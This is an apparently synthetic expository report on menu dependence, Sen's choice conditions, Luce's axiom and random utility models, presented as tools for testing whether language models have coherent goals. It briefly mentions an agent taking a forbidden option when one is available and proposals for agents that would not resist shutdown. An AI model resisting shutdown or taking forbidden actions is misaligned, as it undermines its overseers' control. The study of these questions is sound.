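# Menu-dependent choice as a test of whether an AI system has coherent goals

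## Menus, choices and the idea of a coherent chooser

Menu dependence is a pattern in which adding or removing an option changes how a person or system chooses among the other options. In the simplest case, a chooser takes x when the options are x and y, but takes y when z is added. Economists and philosophers have studied the pattern in people for decades because it breaks the usual link between choices and preferences. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because researchers who want to know whether a trained model has coherent goals rely heavily on observing its choices.

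The pattern looks inconsistent because z seems irrelevant. The chooser did not take z, yet adding it switched their choice from one of the original options to the other. In a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he says that in that case he will have the blueberry.

No single ranking produces these choices. If the chooser always took the highest available option in one fixed ranking, taking x from {x, y} would mean that x ranks above y, but taking y from {x, y, z} would mean that y ranks above x. A tie doesn't explain the choices either, since a chooser who ranked x and y equally would accept either of them from the pair, and this one accepts only x. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) note in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* that the two choices together violate most of the standard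 consistency conditions in economics.

Two rankings together can produce a reversal that no single ranking can. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026), a paper in choice theory, describes a case where one agent chooses from small menus and another from large ones. If the small-menu agent ranks x above y and the large-menu agent ranks y first, the pair will choose x from a small menu of x and y, but y from a large menu that contains both, even though each agent has an ordinary ranking.

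### The basic terms

A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. The diner's menu is {apple, blueberry} at first and {apple, blueberry, cherry} after the waitress comes back.

A *choice function* is a rule that gives the option or options a chooser would accept from each menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) requires the rule C to return only options from the menu, and at least one unless the menu is empty. The diner's rule includes C({apple, blueberry}) = {apple} and C({apple, blueberry, cherry}) = {blueberry}. His rule also covers menus he will never see, so an observer can see only part of it.

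A *preference* is a comparison of two options by how good they are in the chooser's own evaluation, as when the diner prefers apple to blueberry. Strict preference runs one way only: if he prefers apple to blueberry, he does not also prefer blueberry to apple. A full ranking needs two further properties. It has to be complete, so that every pair comes out as better, worse or equal, and it has to be transitive, so that if apple is at least as good as blueberry and blueberry at least as good as cherry, apple is at least as good as cherry. The simplest way to turn a ranking into a choice function is to return, from each menu B, every option that is at least as good as everything else there:

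C(B) = {X in B : X is at least as good as Y, for every Y in B}

*Utility* is a number assigned to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers, for example apple 3, blueberry 2, cherry 1. A chooser who follows the ranking acts as if maximising utility. Only the order matters for choices of this kind, so 300, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking.

*Revealed preference* is the inference in the other direction, from choices back to a ranking. A diner who takes apple when he could have had blueberry reveals a preference for apple over blueberry. There is more than one way to draw this inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* give three rules between them, and for a chooser with one complete, transitive ranking they all recover that ranking. Applied to the x, y, z pattern, they disagree:

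| Rule for inferring a preference | What it infers from the pattern |
|---|---|
| x is at least as good as y if the chooser ever accepts x from a menu containing y | x and y tie |
| x is at least as good as y if the chooser accepts x from the pair {x, y} | x is better than y |
| x is strictly better than y if the chooser ever accepts x and passes over y | x is better than y, and y is better than x |

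The last line is not a preference, because strict preference cannot hold in both directions. The other two are valid rankings, but neither matches the choices. The tie wrongly predicts that the chooser would accept y from the pair, and ranking x above y wrongly predicts that the chooser would reject y from the larger menu.

A chooser who accepts either option from a pair may be indifferent, meaning it considers them equally good, or it may have *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that adds a small bonus to one option and offers the choice again. An indifferent chooser now takes the improved option, but a chooser that hasn't ranked the pair may still accept either. The test assumes that the chooser values the bonus, which needs separate evidence.

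### Why a trained model raises the question

Developers train a language model by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it, and nobody can simply look up in those parameters what the model pursues. The training objective is also an uncertain guide. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 language models choices between tasks and found that the models generally picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. Training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so the researchers suggest that this and many other preferences they found do not follow easily from the training objectives.

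A model's general ability does not show whether its goals are coherent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that capability tests usually have a known correct answer, while tradeoffs between competing ends have none. A model can reason well about each option and still choose in ways that fit no stable preference.

If a model chooses by a complete and transitive ranking, its choices between pairs of options determine its choices from larger menus. Ten tasks, for example, form 45 pairs and 968 menus of three or more, so answers on the 45 pairs would determine what the model would accept from all 968 larger menus, including the ones nobody has tested. If the menu itself affects the choice, the 45 answers guarantee nothing beyond those pairs. Pairwise data would then be a poor basis for a developer who has only offered a model two permitted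 ways of finishing a job and wants to predict what it will do when a forbidden third way is also open.

Menu dependence also makes the order of questions matter. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider a chooser who takes a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. If the chooser is first offered c, declines it, and is then asked to choose between a and b, it ends up with b instead of the a it would have taken from all three. An AI agent that works through a job in stages may well meet its options in this way, and whoever arranges the stages then has some control over the outcome.

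Coherent choices are limited evidence of what a chooser wants, though. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a decision maker who receives two candidates' files in an alphabetical pile and always takes the top one. An observer who thinks the decision maker is choosing between candidates will infer a preference for whoever comes first in the alphabet. Rubinstein and Salant also imagine someone who consistently *minimises* a measure of his own happiness. His choices fit a ranking perfectly, but the ranking is the reverse of what he wants. Language models can also pick an option because of where it appears. Wang and colleagues observed large position biases of this kind in several models, and had to randomise the order of the options and correct for the bias statistically.

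An older dispute concerns whether a machine can have preferences at all. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalist, preferences are states of mind, and machines lack them even if their behaviour fits a ranking. Functionalists instead identify preferences by the role they play in producing behaviour, which leaves room for machines to have them. Wang and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. This definition is enough for testing whether choices are coherent, and it requires no assumption about consciousness or pleasure.

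### What counts as a choice by a language model

A human diner orders one pie, but an experimenter testing a language model has to decide what to record as the model's choice. Different measures can support different conclusions.

The simplest record is **one sampled answer**. The experimenter lists the options and the model names one, so the answer is an element of the menu, as the theory requires. But the answer is partly random, because a model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Suppose a model picks x with probability 0.55 and y with probability 0.45, and adding z to the menu reduces each probability by 5 percent of its value. The ratio between the two probabilities stays the same, yet a single draw from each menu would give x and then y about 24 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.4275). One reversal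 is therefore weak evidence of anything, and experimenters have to repeat the question many times.

The answer format is part of the menu. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the method of asking affects measured preferences, added the answers "Equal" and "Depends" to moral dilemmas that had forced a choice between two actions. The study reasonably left those two answers out of its rankings, but the model had still chosen from four options, not two.

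A richer record is **a probability over the listed options**. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can read the scores behind the next token directly. These scores are called logits. Buchanan and Foster have the model answer with a single option label, and use the standard rule that turns logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches one, which gives an ordinary single choice. Within one prompt the logits are numbers, so they always rank the options transitively. Any incoherence must therefore appear between prompts, when the model scores the same two options again alongside different alternatives. For closed models,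 whose logits are usually unavailable, Buchanan and Foster estimate the probabilities from repeated samples.

Some commercial services sell probabilities. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested one called Jev, which takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Customers compare these numbers across calls, or act when one passes a threshold. Rajput and colleagues object that this treats the probability as a property of the option itself, which is valid only if the rest of the list doesn't affect the odds. Probabilities can reveal shifts far too small to change the answer, but they are also noisy, since two identical calls to Jev typically return slightly different numbers.

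The third kind of record is **an action in an environment**. Wang and colleagues required each model to carry out the task it picked, because they argued that a choice without consequences shows only a stated preference. They cut off the occupational tasks after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose. In a separate setting, they gave models "free time" with a command line and web tools, and recorded what the models did over up to ten turns.

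Actions are closer to what people worry about in deployed agents, but a menu of actions is hard to define. Taking away a web tool removes many possible actions, some of which may never have come up in the model's reasoning, whereas deleting a line from a list of options removes only one. Rubinstein and Salant raise the same difficulty for people, who may describe the alternatives to themselves quite differently from how the researcher does.

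### Three conditions called "independence of irrelevant alternatives"

Much of the literature would call the x, y, z pattern a violation of "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). The phrase covers several different conditions, and a chooser can violate one while satisfying another.

In the sense closest to the pattern, IIA means *contraction consistency*. If the chooser accepts an option from a menu, it also accepts that option from every smaller menu that contains it. The pattern violates this condition because the chooser takes y from three options but refuses it from two. Rubinstein and Salant use IIA this way for choosers who pick exactly one option, and add that a single ranking can account for such a chooser's choices across all menus if and only if the condition holds. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, also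 use it this way, following John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining.

Studies of choice probabilities usually define consistency across menus by *Luce's choice axiom*, under which the ratio of two options' probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both. Suppose a model chooses x with probability 0.75 and y with probability 0.25, a ratio of three to one. If z is added and chosen with probability 0.10, the axiom requires probabilities of 0.675 for x and 0.225 for y. If the probabilities are instead 0.60 and 0.30, the ratio has dropped to two to one and the axiom fails. But x is the most probable option on both menus, so a chooser who always took the most probable option would show no reversal.

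Rajput and colleagues test IIA in this ratio sense. Buchanan and Foster do too, but they only add options that are strictly worse than both original options. They report that language models violate IIA, but that the order of the models' preferences stays relatively stable while the strength of preference changes. A reader who took their "IIA" to mean contraction consistency would get a much worse picture of the models than Buchanan and Foster give.

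*Arrow's condition* applies to methods for combining many people's rankings into one. Kenneth Arrow studied such methods, including voting rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, his condition holds the set of options fixed and varies the voters' rankings. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA respectively. Each voter still ranks A against C as before, so the condition requires the group's ranking of A against C to stay the same, even though B has moved. The condition therefore does not apply to a single chooser facing two menus.

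Arrow added to the confusion by justifying the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in. In that example, the menu shrinks but nobody's preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the example apparently fails to justify the condition, and reports a long debate over whether Arrow had confused his condition with another one.

The shared name is partly justified. Peters and Wakker note that several conditions from the literature, including Luce's, are equivalent when the chooser always picks a single option and any overlap between two menus is itself a menu. Language models that return probabilities fall outside that setting, so the rest of this report uses the specific names.

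A violation of any of these conditions still needs interpreting. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can call choices inconsistent without referring to objectives, values or norms outside them. For example, a polite guest who leaves the last apple but takes one when there are two shows exactly the x, y, z pattern. A model might show it for an equally good reason, because of how the prompt lists the options, or because it pursues no stable goal. We therefore need to ask which violations a reasonable goal could produce, and whether an experiment that adds or removes options can tell the explanations apart.

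## Sen's contraction and expansion conditions

The diner's reversal is only one way a menu can affect a choice. A chooser might be happy with either of two pies on a short list but accept only one of them from a longer list. Another might accept a certain pie when it is paired with any other, but refuse it when all the pies are on offer. Amartya Sen's conditions on choice functions distinguish these patterns. Contraction conditions concern what happens to an acceptable option when the menu shrinks, and expansion conditions concern what happens when it grows. It matters which condition fails, because different kinds of goals violate different conditions.

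### The conditions

As before, C(A) is the set of options the chooser would accept from menu A. A ⊆ B means every option on A is also on B, and A ∪ B is the menu that combines the two.

*Property α*, the contraction consistency described earlier:

If A ⊆ B, x is in A, and x is in C(B), then x is in C(A).

A diner who accepts apple pie from the full dessert list must still accept it after the kitchen runs out of cherry.

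*Property γ*, an expansion condition:

If x is in C(A) and x is in C(B), then x is in C(A ∪ B).

If the diner accepts apple from the lunch list and also from the dinner list, he must accept it from the two lists combined.

*Property β*, also an expansion condition:

If A ⊆ B, x and y are both in C(A), and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B).

Suppose he accepts both apple and blueberry at lunch, and the dinner list has the same pies plus some others. At dinner he must accept both or neither.

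*The weak axiom of revealed preference*:

If A and B both contain x and y, x is in C(A), and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B).

If he ever accepts apple when he could have had blueberry, he must never accept blueberry and refuse apple when both are available.

*The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (2017) states the weak axiom in a form that suits experiments that remove options. If the menu shrinks and at least one previously accepted option remains, the chooser must accept all the remaining options it accepted before and no others. Suppose a chooser accepts x and y from {w, x, y, z}, and the experimenter removes w and y. The chooser should now accept x and refuse z. Property α guarantees that it still accepts x. Property β guarantees that it refuses z, because if it accepted both x and z from the small menu, it would have to accept z from the large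 one too. The weak axiom is therefore equivalent to α and β together.

Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, traces Property α to a 1954 paper by the statistician Herman Chernoff, with a precursor in Nash's work on bargaining. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a version of the weak axiom for consumers in 1938. He wanted to remove utility from consumer theory and rely on a hypothesis about purchases alone, according to Bossert and Suzumura (2009) in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*. Arrow stated the weak axiom for general choice functions in 1959. Sen's 1971 paper on revealed preference contains Property γ.

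### What the conditions guarantee

Suppose there are finitely many options, and we know which ones the chooser would accept from every possible menu. Sen proved in 1971 that α and γ then both hold if and only if the chooser uses a single "better than" relation for every menu and accepts an option exactly when nothing else on the menu is better.

If nothing on menu B is better than x, then nothing on a smaller menu drawn from B is better than x either, which gives α. If nothing on A and nothing on B is better than x, then nothing on A ∪ B is, which gives γ. For the converse, y counts as better than x whenever the chooser refuses x from the pair {x, y}. If the chooser accepts x from B, then by α it accepts x from every pair {x, y} with y in B, so nothing on B is better than x. If nothing on B is better than x, the chooser accepts x from each of those pairs, and joining the pairs one at a time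 with γ shows that it accepts x from B.

Such a relation cannot contain a cycle. If it did, each option in the cycle would be worse than another, and the chooser would accept nothing from a menu of just those options. But the relation need not be transitive. In one of Tyson's examples, w is better than x and x is better than y, but neither w nor y is better than the other. The chooser accepts both w and y from {w, y}, but only w from {w, x, y}, because x is better than y. Adding x makes y unacceptable even though the chooser rejects x too. So α and γ still allow a kind of menu effect, even when one fixed relation produces all the choices.

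Replacing γ with β removes this possibility. A chooser satisfies both α and β if and only if it has a complete, transitive ranking and accepts whatever ranks highest on each menu. Schenone (2023) calls the equivalent statement about the weak axiom a foundational result in economic theory and credits it to Arrow and Sen.

A ranking satisfies α for the same reason as before. It satisfies β because two options that are both at the top of menu A must tie, so if one of them is at the top of B, the other is too. For the converse, call x at least as good as y whenever the chooser accepts x from {x, y}. This compares every pair, because the chooser always accepts something. To show that the comparison is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, and offer all three:

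- If the chooser accepts z from the three, then by α it accepts z from {y, z}. It also accepts y from that pair, so by β it accepts y from the three.
- If it accepts y from the three, the same argument applied to {x, y} shows that it accepts x from the three.

Either way, the chooser accepts x from all three options, so by α it accepts x from {x, z}, and x is at least as good as z. We must also show that the ranking predicts choices from every menu B. By α, anything the chooser accepts from B is at least as good as everything else on B. Conversely, let x be at the top of B and let y be any option the chooser accepts from B. By α, it accepts y from {x, y}. It also accepts x from that pair, because x is at least as good as y, so by β it accepts x from B.

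As Rubinstein and Salant noted, α is enough if the chooser accepts exactly one option from each menu. Property β applies only when the chooser accepts two options from the same menu, so this chooser cannot break it. Tyson's version of the condition, which Sen called β(+), requires that if any option on A is acceptable from the larger menu B, then everything in C(A) is acceptable from B. The two versions are equivalent when α holds. But for a chooser who accepts one option at a time, β(+) is equivalent to α, so it does not hold automatically as β does.

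### A chooser with gaps in its ranking

Now suppose the chooser's preferences are incomplete. It prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, but it has not ranked B against either of them. A rule that accepts only options at least as good as everything else would return nothing from {A-minus, B}. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish this rule from a weaker one, under which the chooser accepts an option unless something strictly better is available. The weaker rule gives these choices:

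| Menu | Options the chooser accepts |
|---|---|
| {A, A-minus} | A |
| {A, B} | A and B |
| {A-minus, B} | A-minus and B |
| {A, A-minus, B} | A and B |

Properties α and γ hold because a single preference relation produces every choice in the table. Property β fails. The chooser accepts both A-minus and B when they are the only options, and it still accepts B when A is added, so β would require it to accept A-minus then too. But refusing A-minus when A is available is not erratic, and A gives the chooser no reason to refuse B. Preference gaps like the one between A-minus and B also appear in proposals for AI agents that would not resist shutdown.

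A chooser with complete preferences could produce the same table. Suppose it values A at 3, B at 2 and A-minus at 1, but notices only differences larger than 1.5. It prefers A to A-minus but is indifferent between B and each of them, so its indifference is not transitive. The failure of β therefore shows that the chooser lacks a complete, transitive ranking, but not which of those two properties is missing.

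A fourth option can help tell the two cases apart. Suppose we add B-minus, a worse version of B, and the chooser always takes B over B-minus but accepts either option from every pair that mixes a version of A with a version of B. No chooser with a fixed threshold can do this. A's lead over A-minus and B's lead over B-minus are each more than 1.5, so they total more than 3. A's lead over B-minus and B's lead over A-minus have the same total, so at least one of them must also be more than 1.5. The chooser would notice that lead and refuse the worse option.

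### Recording one pick at a time

Sen's conditions concern all the options a chooser would accept from a menu, but most experiments on language models record only one pick per question. Tyson interprets this set, C(A), as the options whose selection an observer cannot rule out, so one pick reveals only one member of it.

Treating each pick as the only acceptable option can make a chooser appear to violate α when it does not. Suppose the chooser with the gap picks B from {A, A-minus, B} and A-minus from {A-minus, B}. Both picks are acceptable according to the table, but an experimenter who makes this assumption will record that the chooser takes B from the large menu and rejects it from the small one. If the chooser picks evenly at random among acceptable options, this will happen a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A chooser who is indifferent between two options can appear to violate α in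 the same way.

Asking each question many times helps because the experimenter can then count every option the chooser ever picks from a menu as acceptable. If the chooser picks evenly between two options, ten repetitions will miss one of them only about 0.2 percent of the time. But if it picks one of the two only 5 percent of the time, twenty repetitions will miss that option about 36 percent of the time. This method also counts mistaken picks, so a noisy chooser will seem to accept more options than it does.

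Repetition will not help if the chooser has a fixed habit for settling such cases. A chooser who takes the last acceptable option on the list always picks B when the list is A, A-minus, B, and always picks A-minus when the list is B, A-minus. The experimenter has to shuffle the order to expose the habit.

Single picks can also hide a gap in the chooser's preferences. If the chooser takes B whenever B is available, and otherwise takes A over A-minus, its picks fit the complete ranking B, A, A-minus. Adding a small bonus to A would not expose the gap, because the chooser would still pick B. Such a ranking always exists, because any transitive strict preference with gaps can be extended to one without gaps. Bossert and Suzumura cite the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem for this result. So when a model's picks fit a complete ranking, some of the comparisons in that ranking may come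 only from how the model breaks deadlocks.

### Choosing by several rankings

A chooser might also have more than one ranking and accept the top option of each. Such a chooser can satisfy a condition called path independence, which the economist Charles Plott introduced and which *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* describes as a way of weakening the usual requirement of rationality:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

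Path independence requires a choice made in stages to give the same result as a choice from the whole menu. In the staged choice, the chooser splits the menu into two parts, finds the acceptable options in each, and then chooses again among those. Arrow valued transitivity partly because it makes the final choice independent of the path to it. Path independence keeps this benefit without requiring a single ranking.

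Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, break path independence down into Property α and a condition that bears the name of the Russian mathematician Mark Aizerman:

If C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B, then C(A) ⊆ C(B).

In words, withdrawing only refused options must not make any other refused option acceptable. Property α already ensures that the acceptable options stay acceptable. So a path-independent chooser will accept exactly the same options after an experimenter withdraws one it refuses. The chooser with A, A-minus and B passes this test. Tyson's chooser with w, x and y fails it, because withdrawing the refused x makes y acceptable again.

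According to the Aizerman–Malishevski theorem, as stated in *Choice and Market Design* (2021), a choice function is path independent if and only if there is a finite list of rankings without ties such that the chooser accepts an option exactly when it ranks first on the menu in at least one of them. Choosing this way is path independent because, in each ranking, the best option on the whole menu is also the best in whichever part contains it, so it is chosen in the first stage and comes first again in the second.

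For the converse, we build the rankings from the choices. We start with all the options, rank an acceptable one first, and remove it. We then rank second an option that is acceptable from those left, and continue until none remain. We include every ranking that this procedure can produce. In each ranking, the highest-ranked option from any menu B was acceptable from a set that contained all of B, so by α it is acceptable from B.

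We also need, for every acceptable option b on B, a ranking that puts b ahead of the rest of B. To build it, we keep removing acceptable options that are not on B until the chooser accepts only options that are on B. The Aizerman condition then guarantees that b is one of the accepted options, so b can take the next place in the ranking.

Consider a model with a request for risky information, which it can answer in full, answer in part, or refuse. Suppose it has two rankings:

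- Helpfulness: full answer, partial answer, refusal.
- Caution: refusal, partial answer, full answer.

When the options are a full answer and a partial answer, the model accepts both, because the full answer ranks higher on helpfulness and the partial answer ranks higher on caution. When the options are a partial answer and a refusal, it again accepts both. But when all three are available, the model never gives the partial answer, because it comes first in neither ranking. This violates property γ, which requires an option that is acceptable from both pairs to be acceptable from all three. Property α holds, as it must for any chooser who accepts the top options of fixed rankings.

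Another model could have the same two rankings but reject an option only if another one is better on both. It would make the same choices as the first model from every pair, but it would accept all three options from the full menu, because neither extreme beats the partial answer on both rankings. A developer who tested only pairs could not tell the two models apart, even though only this one would sometimes give the partial answer when all three options are available.

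Kopylov (2019) gives a method for finding the smallest set of rankings that explains path-independent choices. The paper also shows that when two rankings are enough, the choices determine them uniquely in at least 95 percent of cases. The proportion approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows.

In the exceptional cases, however, the observer cannot tell which pair of rankings the chooser has. Suppose one ranking is a, b, c, d and the other is b, a, d, c. Swapping the last two places in both gives a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, which produce the same choices from every menu. The observer would learn that the chooser has two goals, but not whether the goal that favours a over b also favours c over d.

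A genuine violation of α, as opposed to an accident of single picks, is harder to explain by preferences over the listed options. It rules out any single "better than" relation and any collection of rankings that the chooser applies to every menu. Two rankings can produce a violation if the size of the menu determines which one applies, as with the small-menu and large-menu agents described earlier. Other possible causes include norms that refer to the menu, information in the menu itself, and limited attention, including satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough).

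### How many menus a full test needs

The theorems assume that we have seen the chooser's response to every menu. A set of n options has 2ⁿ subsets. One of these is empty and n contain a single option, so the number of menus that involve a real choice is

2ⁿ − n − 1

This gives 11 menus for four options, 1,013 for ten, and 1,048,555 for twenty. With twenty repetitions per menu, even ten options would require 20,260 questions.

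Testing most of the menus is not always enough. Suppose there are ten options and the chooser has nine rankings, each with a different one of the first nine options in first place and the tenth option in second. The chooser accepts an option if at least one ranking places it above everything else on the menu. If a menu includes the tenth option but lacks one of the first nine, the tenth comes first in the ranking that favours the missing option. The chooser therefore accepts everything from 1,012 of the 1,013 menus with at least two options, exactly as if it were indifferent among all ten. It refuses the tenth option only on the full menu, where every ranking's first choice is available.

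A cycle can also go undetected when some menus are never offered. Suppose the chooser picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}, and is never offered all three options together. No ranking fits these picks, but they satisfy α because none of the menus contains another, and they satisfy the weak axiom because no two menus share more than one option. If the experimenter did offer all three options, any choice would violate α, since each option is rejected in one of the pairs.

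Tyson quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger, who warned in 1973 against theories of rationality that allow "gerrymandered satisfaction", in which a chooser meets the conditions only because of gaps in the data.

Economists met the same problem with consumers, whose menus are whatever they can afford at given prices. Bossert and Suzumura report that the weak axiom ensures transitive revealed preferences when there are two goods, but not when there are more, as David Gale showed in 1960. Hendrik Houthakker had already proposed a stronger axiom in 1950, which rules out cycles of any length. An experimenter who has tested only some menus, and recorded every acceptable option on each, can make the corresponding check by treating each accepted option as at least as good as the other accepted options on its menu and strictly better than the refused ones. If no chain of these comparisons that includes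 a strict one returns to its starting point, at least one complete ranking fits the data.

Usually many rankings will fit the observed choices. For example, if the chooser picks y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, the experimenter knows that y ranks first but not how x compares with z. Even if a ranking fits every choice so far, the next menu may produce a violation, whereas an established violation will remain whatever the other menus show.

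## Random utility and probabilistic choice

Sen's conditions concern which options a chooser would accept, not how often it picks each one. Suppose a model picks x over y in 90 trials out of 100. With z added to the menu, it picks x 10 times, y 85 times and z 5 times. An experimenter who counts as acceptable every option the model ever picks will record {x, y} for the first menu and {x, y, z} for the second. This record violates none of α, β and γ, although adding z reversed the model's usual choice between x and y.

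This loss of information can be total for language models. At any temperature above zero, the softmax rule gives every token some probability, so with enough samples a model would eventually pick every option from every menu. Its choice function would then be C(A) = A, which satisfies all of Sen's conditions. To learn anything from such a chooser, we need conditions on P(x, A), the probability that it picks x from menu A.

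### Luce's choice axiom

In symbols, the axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 requires, for any two menus A and B that both contain x and y:

P(x, A) / P(y, A) = P(x, B) / P(y, B)

If no probability is zero, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight w and the chooser picks in proportion to the weights:

P(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(y), where the sum runs over every y in A

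Fixed weights satisfy the axiom because the sum of the weights cancels when we divide one option's probability by another's. Conversely, if the axiom holds, we can let w(x) be the probability of x on the menu of all the options. The probabilities on any smaller menu must have the same ratios as these weights, and those ratios determine the probabilities because the probabilities sum to one.

Setting w(x) = exp(u(x)/τ) turns the formula into the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit. It implies that a new product takes customers from existing ones in proportion to their shares. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) lists models of soft drinks, college choice and transport that rely on this assumption. A language model that uses the softmax can still violate the axiom, because its logits can change from one prompt to the next.

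The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails when options are near-duplicates. In the best-known version of his example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour and so would split evenly between any two of the three options. Luce's axiom then requires the commuter to choose each option a third of the time, so adding the blue bus reduces how often the commuter drives. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. But this changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom.

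### Random utility models and regularity

A *random utility model* can produce the more plausible result. For each choice, the chooser draws a ranking at random from a distribution that is the same for every menu, then picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. P(x, A) is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else on A. The name comes from versions in which the chooser draws a utility number for each option instead of a ranking, but Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, proves that the two versions produce the same choice probabilities.

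The commuter could be drawing each of these four rankings a quarter of the time:

- car, red bus, blue bus
- car, blue bus, red bus
- red bus, blue bus, car
- blue bus, red bus, car

The car comes first in half the draws whether there are one or two buses.

Choosers who satisfy Luce's axiom also fit a random utility model. In one such model, each option has an alarm that goes off at a random time, at a rate equal to its weight, and the chooser picks the first option on the menu whose alarm rings. The probability that x rings first is w(x) divided by the sum of the weights on the menu, as Luce's formula requires. The order in which all the alarms ring ranks the options, and the distribution of this ranking does not depend on the menu.

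Every random utility model satisfies *regularity*:

If A ⊆ B and x is in A, then P(x, A) ≥ P(x, B).

Any ranking that puts x above everything on the larger menu also puts x above everything on the smaller one. Adding options can therefore lower the probability of choosing x but never raise it, a property called regularity. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, describe regularity as the probabilistic counterpart of contraction consistency. The two conditions coincide if every probability is zero or one.

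To see how regularity differs from Luce's axiom, take a chooser who splits evenly between a and b, and consider two possible additions to the menu:

| Menu | a | b | Added option |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 50% | 50% | |
| {a, b, c} | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| {a, b, d} | 60% | 38% | 2% |

Adding c breaks Luce's axiom, because the ratio of a to b changes from 1:1 to 4:3. Regularity holds, since a and b both lose probability. A random utility model also fits these two menus. The chooser could rank a first in 40 percent of draws and b first in 30 percent, and use the ranking c, a, b in 10 percent and c, b, a in 20 percent. Then a beats b in 50 percent of draws (40 + 10), which matches the 1:1 ratio before c was added.

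Almost nobody picks d, but adding it to the menu of a and b raises a's share of choices from 50 to 60 percent, which violates regularity. No random utility model with a fixed distribution over rankings can fit these shares, because a would have to rank above both b and d in 60 percent of draws but above b in only 50 percent.

### When regularity is enough

With three options, regularity guarantees that a random utility model exists, provided that we know the probabilities on every menu. The only way for b to be the best of {b, c} but not the best of {a, b, c} is for a to come first and b second. The ranking a, b, c must therefore have probability

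P(b, {b, c}) − P(b, {a, b, c})

Regularity ensures that this difference is not negative. The other five rankings get their probabilities in the same way. The probabilities of the two rankings that start with a add up to P(a, {a, b, c}), and likewise for b and c, so all six add up to one. Together they reproduce the choice probabilities on every menu. The distribution over rankings is unique because the choice probabilities determine the probability of each ranking.

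With four options, regularity no longer guarantees that a random utility model fits the choices. Suppose a chooser splits evenly on every pair and every triple, but on the full menu {w, x, y, z} it picks x 10 percent of the time and each of the others 30 percent. Adding an option never raises another option's share, so regularity holds. To match the choices from triples, a random utility model would have to rank x above both y and w in a third of draws, and above both y and z in a third. These groups overlap only when x ranks above everything, which happens in 10 percent of draws. So x would have to rank above y in at least 33.3 + 33.3 − 10 = 56.7 percent of draws, but the chooser picks x from the pair {x, y} only 50 percent of the time.

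The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak found the general form of this check in 1960. For each menu D and each option x on it, calculate

K(x, D) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| P(x, E)

The sum runs over every menu E that contains all of D, and |E∖D| is the number of options on E that are not on D. In the example, K(x, {x, y}) is 0.5 − 0.333 − 0.333 + 0.1, or about −0.067. Saito proves that under a random utility model, K(x, D) is the probability that x is the best option on D while everything outside D ranks above x. Probabilities cannot be negative, so every K(x, D) must be at least zero, and these conditions are called the Block–Marschak inequalities.

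In 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that the inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they all hold, some random utility model fits. One can build the rankings from the top down. When only the options in D remain to be placed, x takes the next place with probability proportional to K(x, D). This works because, as Saito proves, the total of K(x, D) over the options in D equals the total probability of arriving at D from the sets with one more option, so each step preserves the total probability.

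The resulting distribution over rankings may not be the only one that fits. The two pairs of rankings that path-independent choices could not distinguish are an example. A chooser who splits evenly between a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c has the same choice probabilities on every menu as one who splits evenly between a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d, so more samples will not distinguish them.

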